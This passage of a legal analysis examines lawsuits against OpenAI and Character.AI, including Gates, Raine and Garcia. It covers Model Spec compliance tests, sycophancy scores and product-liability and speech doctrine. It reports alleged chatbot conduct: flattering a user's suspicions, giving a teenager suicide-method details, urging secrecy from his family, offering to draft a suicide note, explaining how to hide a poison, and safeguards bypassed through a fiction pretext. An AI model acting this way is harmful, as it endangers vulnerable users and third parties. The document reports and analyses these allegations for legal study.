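In August 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 had made significant progress over GPT-4o in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance (Fortune, 2025). On the test in OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, about 14.5% of GPT-4o's answers were sycophantic, compared with less than 6% for GPT-5's standard model. These comparisons suggest that withdrawing the update had not solved the problem. They don't prove that GPT-4o was defective, since companies routinely improve on their older products.

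OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to AIChief, so Gates's experts can't ask it the same questions there. They may need OpenAI to provide the exact version, its settings and the earlier messages. Even then, a model can give different answers to the same question, so the original transcripts would be much better evidence than a reconstruction.

### How closely the models follow the Model Spec

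OpenAI has never claimed that its models fully comply with the Model Spec. In the April 2025 text it wrote, "Our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In March 2026 it repeated that the document was "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". The company usually tries to describe behavior up to three months ahead of what its models can do.

It gave four reasons for the gap. Training may lag behind a new version of the text, or may accidentally teach the wrong behavior, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug. Training also cannot cover every situation. And a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave unexpectedly in a new situation. A conversation that moves over several weeks from household questions to a failing marriage and then to poison could plausibly be one that training did not cover.

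These admissions make it harder for Gates to argue that OpenAI guaranteed compliant answers, but they also show that the company knew some answers would not comply. OpenAI had test results showing this before the alleged chats. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published that February, reported improvement since the previous May but "still significant room for growth".

Outside researchers soon ran their own audit, *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 models from six developers. They divided OpenAI's text into 46 statements and used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, to generate 20 test prompts for each, 920 in all. For their main measure, they had each company's own model judge whether its answers complied with that company's rules. OpenAI scored 0.759, meaning that its model judged about 76% of its own answers compliant. Anthropic scored 0.816 and Google 0.64.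 The researchers chose prompts to elicit both good and bad answers, so these figures do not show how often models fail in ordinary use.

The audit also exposed a problem with the rule on preventing imminent harm, which Gates could use. Most models scored badly on it, but when Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations, they found that some had lost marks for giving potentially lifesaving CPR instructions when the rule called for disclaimers and generic advice. If a court treated the Model Spec as ChatGPT's specification, a helpful answer could count as a departure from it.

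OpenAI published a larger set of results in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 helped write the prompts, and at least one researcher reviewed each one. GPT-5 Thinking then graded every answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7. An answer counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Share of answers that complied |
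|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The first row favors Gates, since GPT-4o had the lowest score. But the test covers topics from honesty to writing style, and a reply that ignores a formatting instruction counts as much as a dangerous one. The prompts describe simple, everyday situations and leave out users who try to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe also judged GPT-4o partly by rules that OpenAI wrote after training it, and they warned readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously.

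In a narrower and more relevant test, OpenAI and Anthropic examined each other's models in 2025. According to VentureBeat, the results showed that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini would cooperate with human misuse. Gates alleges this type of failure, but test results don't establish what happened in a particular chat.

GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes evidence of how models behave from evidence of the processes developers follow, and finds "significant gaps" in what is public. Published scores are evidence of behavior. To learn about the process, Gates would want OpenAI's internal records, especially records of any test of GPT-4o on questions about poisoning and of any decision to release the model despite a poor result.

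### What changed in later versions

Gates cannot hold the summer 2025 chats to rules that OpenAI wrote afterwards, and some of the later rules would have helped his case more. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) added "red-line principles", including a commitment that its models should never facilitate "critical and high severity harms, such as acts of violence". Its examples include genocide, war crimes and torture, so OpenAI could argue that it meant violence on a larger scale than a poisoning within a family. In the same list, OpenAI promises people easy access to safety-critical information, which would support answering a user who says she is afraid of poison.

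OpenAI also replaced the platform level with two new ones. "Root" rules are fixed, and even OpenAI's own messages to the model cannot override them. "System" rules can vary with the product or with characteristics of the user, such as age. The overview's recommended response to harmful instructions changed from "refusal or extra caution" in April to "refusal or safe completion" in October. In a safe completion, the model gives whatever help it safely can, so a user who asks about poison might receive emergency advice but no detail about concealment.

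The change closest to Gates's allegations concerns delusions. In April, the firm rule against encouraging self-harm did not mention them, but by October OpenAI had extended it to delusions and mania. Avoiding sycophancy was still a default rather than a firm rule when OpenAI described the Model Spec in March 2026.

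## Raine v. OpenAI: an earlier suit built on the Model Spec

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. The version of the Model Spec that matters most in *Gates* happens to have the same date, so his parents' suit relies on earlier versions.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines say their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They allege that it gave him detailed information about suicide methods, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

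In October 2025 the Raines filed a *First Amended Complaint* (2025). It contains the same seven claims as the original, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, but gives much more space to how OpenAI changed its rules on self-harm.

### Three sets of rules on self-harm

| Text | What the model should do | The Raines' view |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior guidelines, July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. | This was the safe rule. |
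| Model Spec, May 8, 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. Do not "change or quit the conversation". | OpenAI abandoned refusal to keep users engaged. |
| Model Spec, February 12, 2025 | Do not encourage or enable self-harm. Try to prevent imminent harm, be empathetic and never change or quit the conversation. | OpenAI weakened the rules again by taking self-harm off its list of disallowed content. |

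The Raines' main complaint is about the instruction not to quit the conversation. OpenAI introduced it five days before launching GPT-4o, and they allege that the purpose was to increase engagement. They describe the February 2025 text as a three-step routine in which the model acknowledges the user's feelings, reassures him and keeps him talking. Adam once wrote that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was following its instructions when it allegedly sympathized, told him he did not owe anyone survival and offered to help with a letter.

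That reading is selective. The same text told the model not to enable self-harm or normalize harmful behavior, and helping with a suicide note does both. The older rule was also narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the Raines describe. The passage they reproduce covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and a teenager who says that life feels meaningless is not asking for such content. The February change did not make safety optional either, because the rule on preventing imminent harm was a platform rule.

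It is also uncertain how much these texts affected the model. The Raines point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, after the February revision. But publishing a revision does not retrain a model, and a deepening crisis could also explain the increase. In the May 2024 text, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the document in its current form for training, although parts came from guidance it had used. The Raines need discovery to find out whether the instruction not to quit came from that guidance.

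### Conflicting instructions

The Raines also allege that OpenAI's instructions contradicted each other, which made failure predictable. They say the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also to assume users had good intentions and not ask them to clarify their intent. A model following all of these rules might be unable to tell which requests to refuse.

This argument is weaker in *Raine* than in *Gates*. By the end, Adam had stated his intent, and a rule about ambiguous requests gave ChatGPT no reason to ignore what he had said. Cheryl Gates, however, allegedly gave an innocent reason for asking about poison.

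The Raines' allegation that the Model Spec required refusals is also in tension with their allegation that OpenAI had removed the rule requiring them. They could reconcile the two by distinguishing requests for instructions, which the model still had to refuse, from conversations about suicidal feelings, which it was supposed to continue. But then OpenAI can argue that the dangerous answers broke the new rules as well as the old ones.

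One passage quoted by the Raines would help Gates directly. In the February 2025 text, OpenAI recognized that the model might cause harm by following instructions, for example by "giving advice that helps the user carry out a violent act". OpenAI published this about five months before the alleged poisoning, so it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a user seeking such help.

### A broken rule or a bad rule

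A plaintiff can argue that OpenAI wrote a sensible rule in the Model Spec but sold a model that broke it, which would fit a manufacturing defect claim. Alternatively, a plaintiff can argue that the rule itself was dangerous and the model did harm by following it, which would fit a design defect claim.

The Raines now rely mainly on the bad-rule argument. Their original *Complaint* (2025) described the Model Specs as "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine", which implies that the rules were good but failed. They dropped those words from the amended version and added a history of OpenAI's changes to its rules. Gates, according to press accounts, makes the broken-rule argument. Tech Justice Law has worked on both cases. It helped bring the original Raine suit under its earlier name, the Tech Justice Law Project, but only lawyers from the firm Edelson appear on the amended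 complaint.

The bad-rule argument could strengthen the Raines' case for punitive damages. People at OpenAI chose the words of the Model Spec, so the Raines can try to prove that those people knowingly traded safety for engagement, which would be harder if the model had simply broken a rule by accident. The Raines can also point to safer alternatives, including OpenAI's own earlier rule and the refusals that ChatGPT already gave to requests for copyrighted text. The court orders they want follow from the same argument, and include refusals that users cannot get around and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. Granting those orders would in effect make a judge rewrite part of OpenAI's rules.

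But the Raines must then show that the rule was bad, and there is a reasonable case for staying in a conversation with a suicidal person, because an abrupt refusal might leave them more alone. In response, the Raines cite an open letter from September 2025, in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell suicidal users that it is not human and direct them to people who can help. That would be a middle option between refusing to talk and talking for hours.

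The argument that OpenAI broke its own rule avoids a debate about what a good rule would be, because OpenAI has already written one. But OpenAI can respond by presenting the Model Spec as evidence of care and the bad answer as an isolated failure.

A plaintiff can plead both, because California allows alternative and even inconsistent theories in a complaint, especially when the defendant holds the evidence that would show which is right. Gates would have trouble only if he called the same rule both a sound standard and a defect. He could instead argue that ChatGPT broke the rule on information hazards when it allegedly explained how to hide a poison, and that a different rule, the one against asking about motives, was a poor design choice that made that violation more likely.

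### The launch of GPT-4o

The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. They allege that this reduced months of planned safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They quote an OpenAI employee as saying the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. They also blame the rush for the contradictions in the Model Spec.

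These allegations could support Gates's claim against Altman. But GPT-4o had been on the market for more than a year by July 2025, so Gates would need to show that a longer review in 2024 would have found the problem seen in his wife's chats, and that OpenAI had still not fixed it. Members of the preparedness team reportedly called their testing "squeezed". The team was assessing catastrophic risks, so even a longer assessment might not have covered domestic poisoning.

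The Raines' criticism of how OpenAI tested the model is more useful to Gates. They infer from OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single questions. GPT-4o scored 100% on those tests for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it on longer conversations. The newer test also used harder material, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. That could help Gates if his wife's exchanges took place in one long conversation or if the model could draw on earlier conversations.

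### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025, and NBC News and other outlets reported its contents. The company denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. If anything could be called a cause, the company said, it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product.

OpenAI relied partly on its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. The terms also warned users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as their only source of information. Adam got around some safeguards by saying he was writing a story, but *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had given him the idea.

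Misuse is a complete defense to strict liability in California only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will struggle to prove that about a use it had discussed in its own Model Spec. The terms of use would help OpenAI even less against James Gates because, although his wife may have broken them, he is not suing over his own chats.

On causation, OpenAI said that Adam had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. The Raines' own pleading supports this by quoting him as saying they began when he was about 11. OpenAI also said he had looked for information elsewhere, had told people around him that he was struggling but got no help, and had increased his dose of a medication that carries a warning about suicidal thoughts. None of this necessarily defeats the suit, because a death can have several causes and the Raines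 only have to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor.

OpenAI claims that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It filed the chats under seal, so the public cannot check the count or see what came after each message. The Raines reply that ChatGPT mentioned help and then kept talking. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation. If both sets of figures are right, OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected the danger, which makes any dangerous answers that followed harder to excuse.

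Messages urging the user to seek help would be a weaker defense in *Gates*, because they may protect a suicidal user but do little for a third person whom the user wants to hurt.

OpenAI reportedly also said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly for mental health risks, and argued that federal law barred the claims because it protects online services from liability for other people's content.

### The coordinated proceeding

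California has grouped *Raine* with other ChatGPT cases before a single court. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven other ChatGPT suits on November 6, 2025. Eight days later, the plaintiffs in those suits asked the state's Judicial Council to coordinate them with *Raine*, arguing that the cases involved the same defendants and product and that separate judges might issue inconsistent rulings.

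OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams and is also represented by Edelson. Neither side publicly explained its motives in detail, but the Raines had the oldest case and the most to lose from waiting for the others. Coordination would also spare OpenAI from fighting the same issues in several courts.

Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request on January 30, 2026, and granted it in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3. He included 12 cases:

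- *Fox*, *Shamblin*, *Madden*, *Brooks* and *Gray*, from Los Angeles
- *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Irwin*, *Raine* and *First County Bank*, from San Francisco
- *DeCruise*, from San Diego
- *Jacquez*, from Alameda County

Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, perhaps because it included a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton. Murphy temporarily left her suit out because he had no evidence that the lawyers had given proper notice.

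Of the eight cases in the original request, only *Raine* and *Lacey* involve minors, and four include claims that OpenAI was negligent because it broke the criminal law against aiding suicide, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Each plaintiff still has to prove what happened in their own case.

Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and paused all the cases until a trial judge was assigned. The pause stopped new discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints. He set no trial date. Tech Justice Law described the proceeding as active in October 2026, but there appears to be no public report of a ruling on the merits, a settlement or a firm trial date in *Raine*.

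Bernard and Hendrix reported that *Gates* and other suits were expected to join the coordinated cases, but there is no public sign yet that a judge has added *Gates*. The parties can object, and the judge in charge of the coordinated cases decides whether to add a suit. OpenAI could argue that a poisoning has little in common with suicides and delusions. But Murphy has already included *First County Bank*, which concerns a woman killed by a ChatGPT user. He also named the group the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", a broader title than the "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation" that the plaintiffs had proposed.

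If *Gates* joins, one judge will probably decide for all the plaintiffs whether ChatGPT counts as a product and how much of OpenAI's internal material on GPT-4o they can see. Gates could then use evidence that other plaintiffs' lawyers obtain about the Model Spec, but his case might have to wait for the older ones.

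## Garcia v. Character Technologies: is a chatbot's answer a product or protected speech

OpenAI can try to defeat much of Gates's case before anyone examines his wife's chats. Strict product liability applies only to products, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a software-based service in court filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The First Amendment also limits the damages courts can award for speech, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's written answers are speech. The best-known ruling on both points came in a Florida lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy.

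Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies, in April 2023. The app's users talk to "Characters", chatbots that play celebrities, fictional people and others. Sewell talked mostly to Characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. He became withdrawn and quit the basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the Character that he could come home to her right now. The chatbot asked him to do so, and he killed himself moments later.

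His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing power and licensed its technology. This account comes from her complaint, which the judge had to accept as true when the defendants moved to dismiss the case.

### What the judge decided

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the suit continue. She acknowledged that courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products, and that they disagree about whether virtual platforms such as social media sites are products. Garcia objected in her complaint both to what the Characters said about sex and suicide and to the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to exclude indecent content, and the human mannerisms, such as "Uhm", that made the Characters seem real.

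Conway held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself, and not from ideas or expressions within it. She took this distinction partly from a Florida suit against Lyft, in which the plaintiff said the company's app had distracted a driver who then hit him. His complaint concerned how the app worked, not the content of its messages.

Sewell's case was harder, because the conversations themselves may have harmed him. Conway reasoned that those conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Gates needs a court to accept the same reasoning, since his wife also received only text from ChatGPT.

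The companies based their speech defense on their users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway allowed them to assert that right on the users' behalf, but she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett wrote that when people write an algorithm to remove posts that express a particular view, the algorithm carries out their choice. But she asked whether people make an expressive choice at all when they tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it work out which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second example.

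She therefore left the speech question open and did not rule on whether the app was defective. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* pointed out that she also did not address Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, wanted an appeals court to review the ruling immediately. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that early cases about a new speech technology have an outsized and lasting effect. The court refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). The parties settled in January 2026, a website that tracks AI speech cases reports, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

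### Why the ruling does not bind a California court

A trial judge in San Francisco must follow California's appellate courts on state law and the US Supreme Court on federal law. Conway is a federal trial judge, and her rulings do not bind even other judges in her own courthouse. Her decision about products also interpreted Florida law. The First Amendment applies equally in both states, but she mostly declined to decide the First Amendment questions. A California judge can adopt her reasoning if it seems sound but does not have to.

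OpenAI can cite critics of the ruling. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues that strung-together words are the definition of speech. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he also faults Conway for not discussing *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a federal court in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. That court thought "addictive" was another way of saying that Roblox's interactive features were engaging, and held that expression does not lose protection because it is effective.

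### Rulings since Garcia

No court appears to have publicly decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its answers are protected speech. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was still organizing the plaintiffs' side of the coordinated California cases, appointing four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). There is no public report of a ruling on a demurrer in those cases.

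The federal suits against OpenAI have produced little more. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had objected that the family was already suing over the deaths in state court, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported. The dispute was about overlapping lawsuits, but the ruling means a federal judge could reach the product question before Schulman does.

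A Florida case may produce a ruling closer to *Gates*, because it concerns violence against other people. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has responded to the company's free-speech defense. No decision seems to be public.

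Google is making a slightly different argument in San Jose, where a father is suing over his son's suicide. It says that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). This argument has some force against a claim that one answer was defective, since the next user may get a different one, but much less against a claim about training, which affects every answer.

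For now, the most useful California decisions concern social media, and they conflict:

| Decision | Result |
|---|---|
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (state trial court, March 2023) | Facebook is more like a service than a product. The judge did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. |
| Coordinated *Social Media Cases* (state trial court, October 2023) | The product liability claims fail, but negligence claims can continue. |
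| *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (federal trial court, November 2023) | Some features are similar enough to physical goods to support product liability claims. |

Schulman does not have to follow any of these decisions. If he followed the state judge's October 2023 ruling, Gates would lose his strict liability claims, including any claim that treats the Model Spec as a product specification. Gates could still sue for negligence.

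### The mushroom guide

OpenAI's best precedent for separating ideas from products is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, became critically ill, and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, and the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them. The court explained that a book's paper and binding are a product but its ideas are not. It worried that authors would stop sharing theories if they were strictly liable for every mistake. It also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no general duty to check whether its authors are right.

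The *Winter* court accepted that some information works more like equipment. Other courts had treated aviation charts as products, including a California appeals court in *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), a decision that California trial judges have to follow. The *Winter* court wrote that a pilot uses a chart much as he uses a compass, while the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

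ChatGPT explains general subjects, as an encyclopedia does, but it also applies information to the user's own situation, as a navigation device does. Gates can add that Putnam neither wrote nor edited the mushroom guide, whereas OpenAI built the system that composed the answers. This difference weakens OpenAI's use of *Winter* against his negligence claim.

Gates faces a further problem because the answers Cheryl Gates allegedly received were dangerous if they were correct, whereas the mushroom guide was dangerous because it was wrong. A chatbot that answers a question correctly has, in one sense, worked as intended, unlike a chart that leaves out a mountain. To describe the answer as a malfunction, Gates has to show that ChatGPT was supposed to refuse some questions, and the Model Spec is his best evidence of that.

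### Design and content in Gates's allegations

Gates will prefer to argue that his suit is about ChatGPT's design. That argument is easiest to make about sycophancy, because a flattering model would endorse a user's suspicions whether they were about her husband, her employer or her neighbors. A court could find that tendency defective without disapproving of any particular idea.

*Garcia* is harder to apply to the answers about poison. Gates objects to what they told his wife, and facts about a plant are content on almost any definition. He could argue that the defect was a safeguard that failed to stop the answers. But to find that the safeguard failed, a judge would have to read the answers and decide which information ChatGPT should have withheld.

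Goldman calls the distinction between an app's design and its expression "completely nonsensical". He argues that app design is itself part of a developer's expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He is right that the two are closely connected, but that doesn't mean every design choice deserves the same protection as a book. Lyft's app also communicated with drivers, and a court could still consider whether it distracted them.

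Some judges in social media cases have kept the distinction. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* reports that after one such trial, the court refused Meta's request to undo the result and held that *Moody* had not addressed liability for harm from design features. Meta said it expected to win on appeal. A California appellate decision in such a case would bind Schulman and could settle much of the dispute before *Gates* reaches trial.

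Gates could still win even if ChatGPT's answers are speech. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, says that the Constitution does not protect a chatbot's output just because it is speech. The law has long left some speech unprotected, and instructions for a murder may be an example.

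### The murder manual

In 1993 James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Mildred's former husband had hired him, hoping to inherit money from the boy's legal settlement. Perry had prepared with *Hit Man*, a mail-order manual for contract killers published by Paladin Enterprises, and followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

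The trial judge dismissed the case because of *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. Under *Brandenburg*, the government may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if he means to incite imminent lawless action and his words are likely to produce it. A book that a killer reads at home months before the crime hardly meets that test.

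In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court reinstated the suit. The court reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects people who argue that breaking the law is justified, but *Hit Man* taught readers how to kill without arguing for anything. Someone who deliberately helps a murderer can be liable whether he supplies a gun or a set of instructions. Paladin settled in 1999 and agreed to stop selling the book.

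Gates can use much of this. He too alleges that a company supplied detailed help with killing, and is suing as the target, not the customer. ChatGPT's alleged help was also more personal than Paladin's, which sold the same text to thousands of strangers. Law360 reports that Gates accuses ChatGPT of writing a plan for one woman to use against one man, which resembles an accomplice's advice more than a published book. *Rice* would also help him avoid the *Brandenburg* test, which he would probably fail because nothing in the reported exchanges urged Cheryl Gates to act immediately.

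But *Rice* depended heavily on intent. Paladin had agreed, for its early motion only, that it meant to attract and help criminals and knew they would use the manual to plan murders. The court thought a jury could find intent even without that concession, because the book had so little other use. It also warned that the First Amendment might sometimes bar liability if a publisher merely foresaw that readers could misuse its information.

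OpenAI has made no such concession, and hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for ordinary purposes. The Model Spec makes intent even harder to prove, because it forbade detailed instructions for hurting people. Gates can use the same document to show that OpenAI foresaw such requests, but the *Rice* court thought foreseeability might not be enough. The claims also differ, since Paladin was sued for deliberately assisting a crime, while Gates's known theories are mostly about defects and carelessness.

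The families in *Rice* could also point to the convictions of Perry and the man who hired him, but Gates has no conviction to cite.

Among California's own decisions about careless speech, *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) helps Gates more than *Rice* does. A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers chasing him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict against the station. It held that the First Amendment does not excuse a physical injury just because the defendant caused it with words, and the family did not have to prove that the station wanted anyone to crash.

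Later courts have read *Weirum* narrowly. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), a girl said that other children had attacked her in imitation of a scene in a television film. A California appeals court ruled that she could not recover without proof of incitement. The difference seems to be that the radio station encouraged its listeners to do something dangerous, whereas the network only showed an attack. If the transcripts contain a plan, or repeated encouragement to carry one out, Gates can compare ChatGPT to the radio station. General answers about a plant would leave him closer to the girl in *Olivia N.*

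### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, when the typical problem was an insulting post on a message board. The law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". If a user posts a poison recipe on a forum, a person injured as a result generally has to sue the user rather than the forum.

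A company loses this protection for content that it helped to create. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part", for creating or developing it. That definition seems to fit OpenAI fairly well, because Cheryl Gates wrote the questions but ChatGPT wrote the answers, in sentences that no other person had written.

OpenAI can respond that a language model learns from text written by millions of people and that its answers rearrange what they wrote. This argument is most plausible when a chatbot searches the web and quotes a page. It is much weaker for a plan tailored to one marriage, which no website could have contained. Two of the original sponsors of Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that the law does not protect text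 a program writes itself, though neither his comment nor the sponsors' is binding.

Courts have had few occasions to decide whether Section 230 protects chatbot makers. The first suits over conversational AI have mostly turned on theories that do not depend on it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). Even companies that host other people's posts have had trouble using Section 230 against design claims. In February 2026, a state judge in San Jose tentatively refused to dismiss California's suit over TikTok's algorithms under Section 230, as Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reported. TikTok had a stronger Section 230 defense than OpenAI does, because TikTok's users made the videos.

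### Engineering or editing

Both sides can use the Model Spec. Gates can cite it as evidence that OpenAI engineers ChatGPT's behavior. OpenAI writes down what the model should do, trains it accordingly and measures how often it complies. This process is much like how companies develop physical goods, and unlike how most authors write essays.

OpenAI's lawyers may compare the Model Spec to a newspaper's editorial policy. The people who wrote it decided which subjects to approach cautiously, how charitably to read a question and when to challenge a user's opinion. Newspapers also write such policies and train people to follow them, without turning their articles into products. In *Garcia*, Conway doubted that a human being had made an expressive choice behind the chatbot's words. OpenAI could respond by pointing to the many choices that identifiable people made in writing the Model Spec.

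That argument works much better for answers that follow the Model Spec than for answers that violate it. In *Raine*, the parents challenge an instruction that OpenAI deliberately wrote, so the company can argue that they want a court to punish its editorial judgment. Gates alleges that ChatGPT violated OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI would have to defend an explanation of how to hide a poison as its own expression, even though its published policy was to withhold such information. It could instead invoke the user's right to receive the answer, as Character Technologies did, but few judges will want to extend that right to instructions for killing someone.

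Relying on editorial choice would also undermine a Section 230 defense, because emphasizing that OpenAI's staff shaped ChatGPT's answers makes it harder to describe those answers as someone else's information. A defendant can plead inconsistent defenses, so OpenAI does not have to choose immediately. Goldman suspects that the *Garcia* defendants emphasized the listeners' rights partly to avoid saying who had published the chatbot's words.

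The Model Spec probably helps Gates more than OpenAI at this stage, provided that he presents refusal as a safety feature that OpenAI designed and tested, because product law often deals with features that fail. If he instead asks the court to compare each sentence of an answer with the text of the Model Spec, OpenAI could object that he is suing over words. Even if he wins the argument over products, he would still face the *Barker* tests for a defective design.

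## Barker v. Lull Engineering: how a product's design is judged defective

In August 1970, Ray Barker had to fill in for an absent coworker and operate a high-lift loader, which he had driven only a few times. He was lifting lumber to the second story of a building at the University of California at Santa Cruz, on ground that sloped in several directions, when the load seemed to tip. Coworkers shouted at him to jump. He did, and a piece of falling lumber hit him.

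Barker sued the manufacturer, Lull Engineering. His main expert said the loader needed outriggers, which are mechanical arms that rest on the ground to steady a machine. The expert said it also needed a seat belt and roll bar, which would have let Barker stay in the cab. Lull's experts answered that the loader wasn't meant for steep ground and that a seat belt could trap an operator who had to get out quickly. The judge told the jurors that a design was defective only if it made the loader "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and they found for Lull by ten votes to two.

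Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.*, Acting Chief Justice Tobriner (1978) reversed that judgment. He objected to the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" because it put too heavy a burden on injured people, and to "intended use" because manufacturers must also plan for foreseeable misuse. He replaced the old instruction with two tests, and a plaintiff can win under either.

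Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff proves that the design caused his injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Jurors can consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had.

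Tobriner shifted the burden of proof because the manufacturer knows far more about alternative designs than the person it injured. If jurors could not decide from the evidence whether the loader was better without outriggers, Barker would win that issue. Similarly, if a jury could not decide whether a stricter ChatGPT would do more good than harm, OpenAI would lose. But Gates would first have to prove that the design contributed to his poisoning.

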